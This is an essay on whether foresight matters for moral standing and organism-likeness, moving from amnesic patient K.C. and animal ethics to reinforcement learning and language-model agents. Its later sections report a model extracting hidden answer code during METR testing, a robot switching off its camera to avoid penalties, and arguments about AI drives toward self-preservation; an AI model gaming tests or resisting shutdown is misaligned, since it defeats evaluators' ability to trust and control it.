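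When Kwan asked how they had decided, D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his profession. Four of the others, including K.C., mentioned a "gut feeling". When asked what he would do with the money, K.C. said he supposed he would "put it in the bank".

Kwan considered whether the men might have followed a rigid rule, such as rejecting every offer below a certain amount. A single cutoff can't explain the results, because it would make $2,000 in a week worth the same as $2,000 in ten years, and the men valued money less the longer the delay. A rule that took account of the delay could explain the choices, but it would have to represent the delay somehow.

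Reminders of personal future events can make healthy people more patient, and many people who use drugs too. Kwan found the same effect in most of her amnesic patients, who couldn't imagine the events in much detail. Knowing that a holiday is coming may therefore be enough to affect someone's choice, even if they can't picture it.

### What K.C. understood about time

Craver and colleagues argue that people with this kind of amnesia are not "stuck in time", as writers often describe them. K.C. knew that nobody can change the past and that he could change the future "by doing different things". He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order on a timeline, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. However, he placed the events closer together and closer to the present than they really were.

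On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the lowest 1% on living for present pleasure, only slightly higher on fatalism, and high on concern with the future. Before his accident he was a bit of a daredevil and worked for rock bands, but afterwards he was calm and quiet. His answers may partly reflect how he thought people ought to live, since he couldn't remember how he had behaved last week.

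He also made choices that psychologists have explained by imagined regret. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This combination, the Allais paradox, violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

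One explanation of the Allais paradox is that people imagine the regret they would feel if they turned down a guaranteed million and got nothing. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues tested this idea with people who can't imagine their own futures in detail. One of them, K.C., was as prone to the paradox as healthy people. Either he could take possible regret into account without picturing it, or regret isn't the right explanation.

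People usually discount future losses less than future gains, perhaps because waiting for something bad is unpleasant. If anticipating that feeling requires picturing the wait, people with amnesia should show a smaller difference. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, compared six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people, and found a similar difference in both groups. They suggest that general knowledge about oneself is enough, such as knowing that one hates waiting for bills, even without remembering a particular bill.

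### When the wait is real

K.C. and the others never actually had to wait when they made their choices about money. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced* (2023), Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues therefore gave seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people a task with real delays. Participants could look at a photograph immediately, partly covered by black lines, or wait between 1 and 25 seconds to see all of it. The researchers added waiting time later, so choosing the covered photograph didn't finish the task any sooner.

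For 13 of the 16 healthy people, the full photograph lost half its value within 25 seconds. This happened for only two of the seven people with amnesia, who mostly kept choosing to wait as the delay grew. If anything, they were too patient, though we would expect people who cannot picture their own future to be impatient. The same patients made normal choices about imaginary money.

The patients also enjoyed the photographs about as much as the healthy people did, so a difference in enjoyment doesn't explain the result. They made more mistakes on trials with an obviously better option, but they did so in both tasks, so inattention is unlikely to explain a difference that appeared in only one. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus may help people combine the experience of waiting with the value of the reward.

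The pigeons and monkeys in the food experiments actually waited, whereas K.C. only made choices about money. We can't tell from those choices how he would have done in a task like theirs, which limits how much we can infer from his case about other animals.

The small number of patients is another limitation. The study of losses could reliably detect only very large differences between the groups, of about 1.26 standard deviations or more. These studies could therefore miss a modest effect of picturing the future on people's choices. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether steep discounting and poor imagination of the future occur together in Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Even if they do, these conditions affect much else besides imagination, so one problem need not cause the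 other.

### Valuing without picturing

K.C. gave normal weight to money ten years away, though he couldn't picture himself receiving it. The reverse may also happen, since people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can describe what an action will lead to but often don't act accordingly. So we can't infer how well someone can picture a later outcome from how much he values it.

But K.C. still knew that he was choosing between money now and money later, because he had general knowledge of time and could apply it to himself. He is therefore not a counterexample to the represented-future claim, unless we define representing the future as picturing it. On that definition, someone who knows the date of her next dental appointment but can't picture the appointment wouldn't be representing it, which seems wrong.

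K.C.'s choices also did not show that he could plan, because choosing $2,000 in a year takes much less than carrying out a plan. To save for a holiday, for example, he would have had to keep track of what he was saving for and the steps he had already taken. He had great difficulty forming new memories, so he would probably have needed a notebook or another person to help him.

### Singer on desires about the future

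Some descriptions of amnesia suggest that a life is worth less if the person living it cannot picture their future. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one patient as a man without a past or future, isolated in a single moment. Does lacking foresight lower someone's moral standing, meaning how much it matters, for their own sake, what happens to them?

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks foresight is important to the ethics of killing. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argues that any being that can suffer has interests that count, and that similar pains count equally whoever feels them. Killing raises a further question, because some beings want to go on living. Singer thinks a being can want that only if it can see itself as existing over time. Killing such a being frustrates its desires about the future. In his view, a fish struggling on a hook wants the pain or fear to stop, but that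 doesn't show that it prefers living next week to not living.

Someone can want to be alive in thirty years without picturing that time. K.C. understood that he had a future and that he could affect it, so he could have had the kind of desire that concerns Singer, and killing him painlessly could have frustrated it.

He may still have had fewer such desires than a student with plans for the next ten years. If killing is worse the more desires it frustrates, killing a contented man who wants nothing in particular is less wrong than killing the student. Many people would reject that conclusion. Singer could reply that killing the contented man also deprives him of future happiness and hurts those who love him. This reply helps, but it means that much of the wrong doesn't depend on desires about the future. Singer later came to favour utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain instead of desires.

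Suppose a mouse can feel pain and pleasure but has no idea of any later moment. We don't know whether real mice are like this. On Singer's earlier view, hurting the mouse is still wrong, but killing it painlessly doesn't frustrate a desire to go on living. He argued that if the mouse would have had a happy life, creating an equally happy mouse could make up for the loss. One objection is that the second mouse's happiness doesn't benefit the first. The first mouse would have enjoyed its food tomorrow even though it doesn't want that food today, just as a baby with no wish to learn to read can benefit from reading later.

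### Regan's subjects-of-a-life

Tom Regan rejects the idea that one animal can replace another in this way. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that every "subject-of-a-life" has inherent value, which doesn't depend on its usefulness to anyone else. Such a being has beliefs, desires, perception, memory, feelings, a sense of the future that includes its own, and a life that can go well or badly for it. It can also act to get what it wants, and it remains the same individual over time. Regan thinks mentally normal mammals at least a year old clearly qualify.

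K.C. had factual memories of his own life and knew that he had a future. He would fail Regan's criteria of memory and a sense of the future only if Regan required him to relive his past and picture his future, and nothing in Regan's argument seems to call for that. Regan thinks an animal already has some sense of the future if it acts now to satisfy a desire a little later, which takes much less foresight than planning for next winter.

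A mouse with no sense of the future doesn't meet Regan's full description of a subject-of-a-life. But Regan treats being a subject-of-a-life as sufficient for inherent value, not necessary, so the mouse may still have inherent value. If its life can go well or badly for it, it is hard to see why it should also need a sense of the future. A defender of Regan could say that he included a sense of the future to pick out clear cases, which would make sense but would leave foresight with little moral importance of its own.

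Regan also denies that inherent value comes in degrees, so an animal doesn't gain more of it by planning further ahead. He does think death can harm some beings more than others. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that holds only four, he would sacrifice the dog, because death would deprive it of fewer opportunities for satisfaction. But a being can lose opportunities it never foresaw. K.C. lived for more than thirty years after his accident, and dying in 1981 would have deprived him of those years whether or not he could picture them.

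### McMahan's time-relative interests

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) argues that the strength of a being's interest, at a particular time, in continuing to live depends on how much good its future would contain and how closely its present mind is connected to its mind in that future. McMahan calls this a time-relative interest.

Suppose two animals each have ten good years ahead, worth 10 units a year, or 100 in total. If the first animal's connection with its future has a strength of 0.9 and the second's has a strength of 0.2, their present interests in those futures are 90 and 20. McMahan doesn't assign such numbers, and a real calculation would let the connection weaken over the years. This weighting differs from ordinary discounting because it depends on how the being's mind continues over time, not on how much the being cares about later rewards.

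McMahan illustrates the idea with a 20-year-old who will die within five years unless she has a treatment that erases all her memories and radically changes her personality. With it, she could expect about sixty more years, mostly happy ones. Many people would hesitate to accept the treatment. This suggests that we care partly about how strongly we would still be connected to the person living those years.

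K.C.'s accident had some of the same effects, since he lost his memories of events and his personality changed. But he kept much of his knowledge and still knew who he was, and his character appears to have been fairly stable after the accident. McMahan counts continuing beliefs, desires and character as connections, so K.C. at 40 would still have had a substantial interest in being alive at 41, though perhaps a weaker one than someone with normal memory.

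McMahan thinks that persons, beings with sufficiently developed minds, are owed equal respect, and that killing them is equally wrong however weak their time-relative interests are. K.C. could reason and understood himself as someone with a past and a future, so he would surely count as a person, and killing him would have been as wrong as killing anyone else. Critics can object that this makes a small difference in mental capacity matter enormously at the boundary of personhood. McMahan accepts that the boundary is a problem, but without something like it his account would rank people's lives by how strongly their minds are connected over time.

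The mouse would have a very weak interest in tomorrow's pleasures, because little in its mind today connects it with them. Its interest today in avoiding tomorrow's pain may be weak for the same reason, but McMahan can say that causing the pain still matters, because the mouse will have a strong interest in avoiding it when tomorrow comes, and this later interest counts too. If we kill the mouse painlessly today, it will have no later interests. This explains why pain could matter so much for an animal that lives in the present while death matters less, though anyone who thinks death is bad for the mouse simply because it loses tomorrow's pleasures will still disagree.

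### A bacterium and a ghost

Singer, Regan and McMahan disagree about what K.C. or the mouse would lose by being killed, but this doesn't affect whether either is an organism. K.C.'s heart, lungs and immune system kept working during the interview in which he couldn't say what he would do the next day. Even a convincing argument that his death mattered less because of his amnesia would give us no reason to think he was less organism-like.

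A bacterium is organism-like, but on Singer's view it has no interests that count if it feels nothing. Running out of sugar is bad for its survival, but that doesn't mean the bacterium minds. A ghost that could suffer would have moral standing for Singer even if it had no body to maintain and didn't resemble an organism.

Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing has a good of its own and deserves moral consideration. On his view, a bacterium has moral standing because it is an organism, even though it has no foresight.

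## Artificial agents with short and long horizons

A programmer can change how much weight a simulated creature gives the future by changing its discount factor, γ, while leaving the rest of the creature the same, which nobody can do with a living animal such as a jay. Simulations are therefore a good way to find out how much a creature must value later outcomes to keep itself in good condition. Other artificial agents help us investigate whether a long horizon is enough to make something organism-like.

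### Reward as relief

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the creature's bodily needs instead. Their creature has internal variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, and each has a set point, the level that suits the creature best. The deviation, D, measures how far the creature is from its set points overall. The reward at each step is the fall in D:

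rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

If a meal takes a hungry creature from D = 5 to D = 3, the reward is 2. The same meal would take a full creature past its set point, so D would rise and the reward would be negative.

The creature learns to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every deviation after the first appears twice. D₁ appears as −D₁ and as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and as γ²D₂, which make −(1 − γ)γD₂, and so on. If γ is below 1 and the deviations stay within some limit, the sum is therefore

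D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The creature can't change D₀, the deviation it starts with, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the discounted sum of its later deviations. A creature that only seeks reward therefore also looks after its body. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) gets the same result in continuous time, with ln γ in place of −(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, ln γ is about −0.105 and −(1 − γ) is −0.1.

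With γ = 0, the sum reduces to D₀ − D₁. The creature takes whichever action leaves it closest to its set point at the next step. It still regulates itself, as long as moves in the right direction help immediately.

With γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the later deviations drop out. The rewards over n steps add up to D₀ − Dₙ, so only the start and the end matter. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills. If each metre up subtracts as much as each metre down adds, regardless of when the walker covers it, the total depends only on where the walker starts and finishes. They conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable.

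That result would be a problem for the view that organisms must value the distant future as much as the present, but it depends on defining reward as a change in deviation. If the reward at each step were −D instead, a creature with γ = 1 and a life of fixed length would prefer the path with the smallest total deviation, so it would look after itself without discounting.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated creatures with one internal variable, which could move up or down by one unit in each trial. With γ = 0.9, a creature that started 30 units from its set point never got more than 40 units away in a million trials. It moved at random at first, but long runs in one direction are rare, and it learned from each small punishment to turn back, so it learned to avoid the dangerous extremes without reaching them.

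The creatures also avoided extreme deviations when Keramati and Gutkin started them at the set point and changed γ to 0 or 1. Setting γ to 0 was enough because every step towards the set point reduced the deviation immediately. The result for γ = 1 is more surprising. Perhaps the creatures stayed safe because they were still learning, and immediate punishments affect a learner before it learns that it can make up for them later.

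### Crossing hot ground

A myopic creature does worse when it has to go through something bad to reach something good. Suppose a creature is too hot, with D = 5, and there is shade across a strip of even hotter ground. If it stays put, D remains at 5. If it crosses, D rises to 7 for one step and then falls to 0 for good.

Staying doesn't change D, so its rewards add up to 0. Crossing brings a reward of −2 and then, one step later, a reward of 7, so its value is −2 + 7γ. The creature crosses only if this value is above zero, so γ must exceed 2/7, or about 0.29.

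If the hot strip takes n steps to cross, the value becomes −2 + 7γⁿ, and the creature needs a higher γ:

| Steps on hot ground | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.4 steps |
| 5 | 0.78 | 4.5 steps |
| 10 | 0.88 | 8.5 steps |
| 100 | 0.988 | 80 steps |

How long a planning horizon the creature needs to survive depends on its environment. If it can live at D = 5 indefinitely, a myopic creature will be uncomfortable but survive. If D = 5 would kill it within a day, it needs a γ above the threshold. If there is shade in every direction with no hot ground in between, it can survive with no planning horizon at all (γ = 0).

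A very high γ can also be dangerous with this kind of reward. Suppose the ground is so hot that crossing it raises D to 700, which would kill a real animal. At γ = 0.9, crossing is worth −695 + 630 = −65, and the creature stays where it is. At γ = 1, crossing is worth −695 + 700 = 5, the same as the safe crossing.

Animals do make detours of this kind. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever. During an infection, body temperature moves away from its normal level, which helps the body's defences and so reduces the total deviation in the long run. But a mouse with a fever presumably hasn't weighed the short-term discomfort against the later benefit. Natural selection built the response into its body. Similarly, a creature with an inborn reflex to walk towards shade would cross the hot ground even with γ = 0. The thresholds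 in the table apply only to creatures whose own valuation decides what they do.

Learning to prepare for a disturbance also requires some concern for later outcomes. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up when the cue appeared. A simulated creature learned to warm up an hour before its dose. It could not have learned this with γ = 0 and time steps shorter than an hour, because warming up early initially moves its temperature away from the set point.

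Even so, the creature only had to store a value for each action, including warming up after the cue, as Samiei and colleagues' programs did. It didn't need to picture the ethanol. Yoshida and colleagues note that the creatures in most studies of this kind have no explicit model of their bodies or surroundings.

Unlike a rat, a simulated creature of this kind is not harmed by a large D. D reached 61 for one of the creatures that Keramati and Gutkin ran, and nothing in the program broke. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives its creatures a "vulnerable body", in which a bad internal state makes itself harder to correct, just as a starving animal grows too weak to hunt. This makes the simulation more like an organism without requiring any change in γ.

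### Tasks that take people sixteen hours

The best-known artificial agents with long horizons are built on language models. A language model produces text, and software around it lets it run commands, read the results and continue, so it can work on a task for hours. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures how long a task such an agent can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The estimates come from over a hundred software tasks.

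These horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure was 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, though METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

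Later models have been even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, mainly to judge how much it would speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for such research were becoming harder to measure.

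METR measures an agent's time horizon in human working time, so a time horizon of 16 hours is not a planning horizon of 16 hours. The agent may finish the task much faster than a person would and, more importantly, may not have to look far ahead. Suppose a task consists of correcting 200 separate errors in a program, and each takes a person five minutes. The whole task takes a person almost 17 hours, but an agent could do it by finding an error, correcting it and looking for the next one.

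If the agent corrects each error with a probability of 99.65%, it has about a 50% chance of correcting all 200. If that probability rises to 99.83%, it has about a 50% chance of correcting 400, and its time horizon doubles to 33 hours even though it looks no further ahead.

Other long tasks do require planning. A database designer has to consider what other programs will need from the database later, and a poor choice in the first hour can ruin the work done in the tenth. So a long time horizon is some evidence that an agent can plan, but it doesn't measure how many steps ahead the agent looks or how much the agent values anything. A person can complete a two-day task that she doesn't care about, and a program can complete one without having a discount factor.

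People also disagree about what these figures mean for ordinary work. Lee points out that the test tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so the slower growth is better evidence for his view than the shorter times. Even if he is wrong and agents can do a month of ordinary office work, the horizon would still measure the length of tasks.

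### Do long tasks require wanting something?

How an agent handles a long task might still tell us something about what it is like, because a plan made at the start can rarely be carried out unchanged. An AI agent opening a shop in another city might find that the landlord pulls out, the permit requires a form nobody mentioned, and the supplier goes bankrupt. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a system that succeeds at such tasks must keep steering back towards its target, whatever gets in the way. He counts this behaviour as wanting, regardless of whether the system has feelings. He would therefore find it extremely surprising if AI systems became good at long tasks without wanting things more in this sense. He doesn't claim that they would want what their designers trained them to pursue.

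A chess program wants something in Soares's sense, but only within the game. It works toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but does nothing if someone knocks over the board. How much an agent wants in this sense therefore depends on how many kinds of obstacle it can get around.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system could be very good at working out what to do next to achieve X without wanting X, and would help just as well with Y if someone asked. The shop's owner could describe each new setback to the system, follow its advice, and get the shop open. We could say the system wants to open the shop because it keeps proposing good ways to do so, but the owner can change what it wants in this sense by typing a different request. Christiano thinks the usual arguments about dangerous AI need a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't easily redirect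 or test. In his view, Soares's argument gains much of its force by moving from the weaker sense to the stronger one.

I think Christiano is right that a model that only answers questions need not want anything. But I think Soares is right about the whole system when software repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries out its answers. Together, the model and the software keep returning to the same target for as long as the software runs.

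How firmly agents keep to their target is a separate question. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which the growing record of an agent's work dilutes the original task until the agent is in effect pursuing something else. Engineers can counter this by showing the model the original request again, but then the persistence comes partly from the engineers. Soares could reply that agents that drift will fail at more long tasks, so success at them should still be associated with steadier wants.

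Who is right doesn't matter much for our question. The shop-opening agent could want to open the shop in either sense and still have nothing of its own to maintain. Once the shop is open, the agent could stop for good without having failed at anything.

### Would a long-term goal bring a drive to survive?

An agent that plans to open a shop can't do so if somebody switches it off first. An agent with almost any long-term goal therefore seems to have a reason to keep itself running, and perhaps to collect money and computing power too. If long horizons reliably led to self-preservation, they might make a machine organism-like.

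In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the first step. He accepts that self-preservation helps with most final goals, but this applies only to systems that act on a final goal, and many capable systems respond to requests without having one. He also doesn't expect a drive to survive to appear by default. Selection for survival shaped every animal's abilities, because organisms that didn't keep themselves alive left no descendants. Developers instead adjust an AI model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and they don't measure the model's own persistence.

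Organisms also have to act to stay in existence. A mouse that did nothing would die within a week. An AI system can persist without acting, as a model does when it is stored unchanged on a disk for ten years.

Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people have bred to be useful and pleasant. The comparison partly works against him, because a dog bred to please people still gets hungry and runs away from danger. He could reply that dogs inherited these drives from wolves, while AI systems have no wild ancestors. But he concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to go on living, and that they can imitate that desire when the context calls for it. He thinks such learned patterns are easier to change than drives that underlie everything an animal does. That seems plausible, but how easily they change needs to be tested in each system.

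Drexler's conclusion requires only that some highly capable systems lack survival drives, not that all of them do. That is enough here too, because one system with a long horizon and no drive to survive would show that a long horizon does not require such a drive.

Even an agent that did protect itself would differ from an organism. If the shop-opening agent cares only about the shop, its own continuation matters to it only as a means, so it should be willing to let a better agent replace it. A mouse's body keeps working to stay alive even when a fitter mouse is present.

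### Whose goals are they?

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger goes further and denies that algorithms are agents at all. Like Moreno and Mossio, he starts from the fact that organisms manufacture themselves. An organism's first goal is to keep doing so, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's goals come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives, so on his view it always acts on somebody else's behalf. He thinks that bacteria have agency and that a language model almost certainly never will.

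One objection is that a bacterium's goals also come from outside, since natural selection shaped them before the cell existed. Jaeger's better answer is that a bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in sugar, whereas a chess program that plays badly or a thermostat that lets the room get cold stays exactly as it was. The bacterium differs because it makes itself, which matters much more than where its goals first came from.

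Jaeger also predicted that algorithms would not come close to general intelligence, because he thought they couldn't deal with ill-defined problems. Language models can do far more now than when he wrote, which counts against his pessimism about their abilities. This progress doesn't affect his point about self-manufacture, since a model that can do two days of programming makes no more of its own hardware than one that can do thirty seconds.

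The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes nearly the opposite view in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency". He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some also use a model of their surroundings to search through the possible outcomes of different actions, and he thinks these can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. On his account, then, a planning horizon matters only for this richer kind of agency.

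Jaeger and Butlin disagree more about what "agent" means than about the machines. Both could accept that a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to reward and doesn't build its own parts, but only Jaeger requires an agent to do so. A reinforcement learner is therefore an agent without being organism-like if Butlin is right, and neither an agent nor organism-like if Jaeger is right.

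In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) attributes the difference between living things and simulated agents to their hardware. He argues that in a living thing, thinking and physical processes are inseparable, and the random fluctuations of its parts help produce its actions. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs reliably. He thinks that simulated agents therefore lack motivation of their own, and that this is why they cheat. His example is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its designers reward it for not seeing any mess.

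The cheating is weak evidence for this, because animals do much the same when they seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal misjudges how much the saccharin will reduce its deviation. A rat that drinks saccharin has motivation of its own if anything does, so a system can have such motivation and still pursue the sign of a reward instead of the reward itself. Kiefer also acknowledges that his basic account of life and agency is so broad that it seems to rule nothing out, since all physical systems fluctuate a little.

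### A planner with nothing to maintain

A hypothetical program that plans the growth of a port can help test whether a long horizon is enough to make an agent organism-like. The program simulates fifty years of trade, compares thousands of building schedules and revises its choice whenever the forecasts change. Its discount factor is 0.99 per year, so a benefit in the fiftieth year keeps about 61% of its value. Its cognitive light cone would be large by Levin's measure.

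A program that makes long-range plans for a port is not organism-like. Technicians supply its power and replace its broken disks. A bad plan may ruin the port, but the program will run as well as before. None of the futures it considers affects whether it keeps running, so simulating five hundred years would not make it more like an organism.

A hypothetical robot lives in a pond, where it collects dead leaves, ferments them for energy and uses scrap to rebuild its worn parts. At each moment, it does whatever will leave its energy and its joints in the best state one second later. When its energy runs low, its arms slow down and it collects fewer leaves, so it can starve. Its planning horizon is one second, yet it resembles an organism much more closely than the port planner does.

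Nobody has built such a robot, but researchers have proposed some of what it would need. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests giving AI systems internal variables, such as energy, heat and strain, that track the system's own condition separately from its success at tasks. A weight, λ, sets how much that condition counts. This is meant to ensure that success at a task can never make up for a breakdown inside the system, but whether it does depends on how the two are combined. If the system subtracts λ times an internal penalty from the task reward, with λ = 10 and a penalty of 5, a reward of 51 is enough to outweigh the breakdown. A system that must not destroy itself needs a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches damage it can't recover from.

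Researchers have also rarely tested whether a learning agent can look after itself for long. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, finds that none of the work it covers tests a single agent that keeps revising how it balances time, goals and risk over a continuing lifetime, without separate tasks or resets. All animals do at least some of this, including those that look only a few seconds ahead.

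A defender of long horizons could instead improve the port planner. Suppose it foresees that the port authority will stop paying for its electricity in twenty years, and starts earning money so that it can pay the bill and order new disks itself. Its foresight would have helped make it more organism-like. But a much simpler program could do the same job by earning money whenever its account fell below a certain level and ordering a disk whenever one failed. That program would resemble an organism in the same respect without planning ahead.
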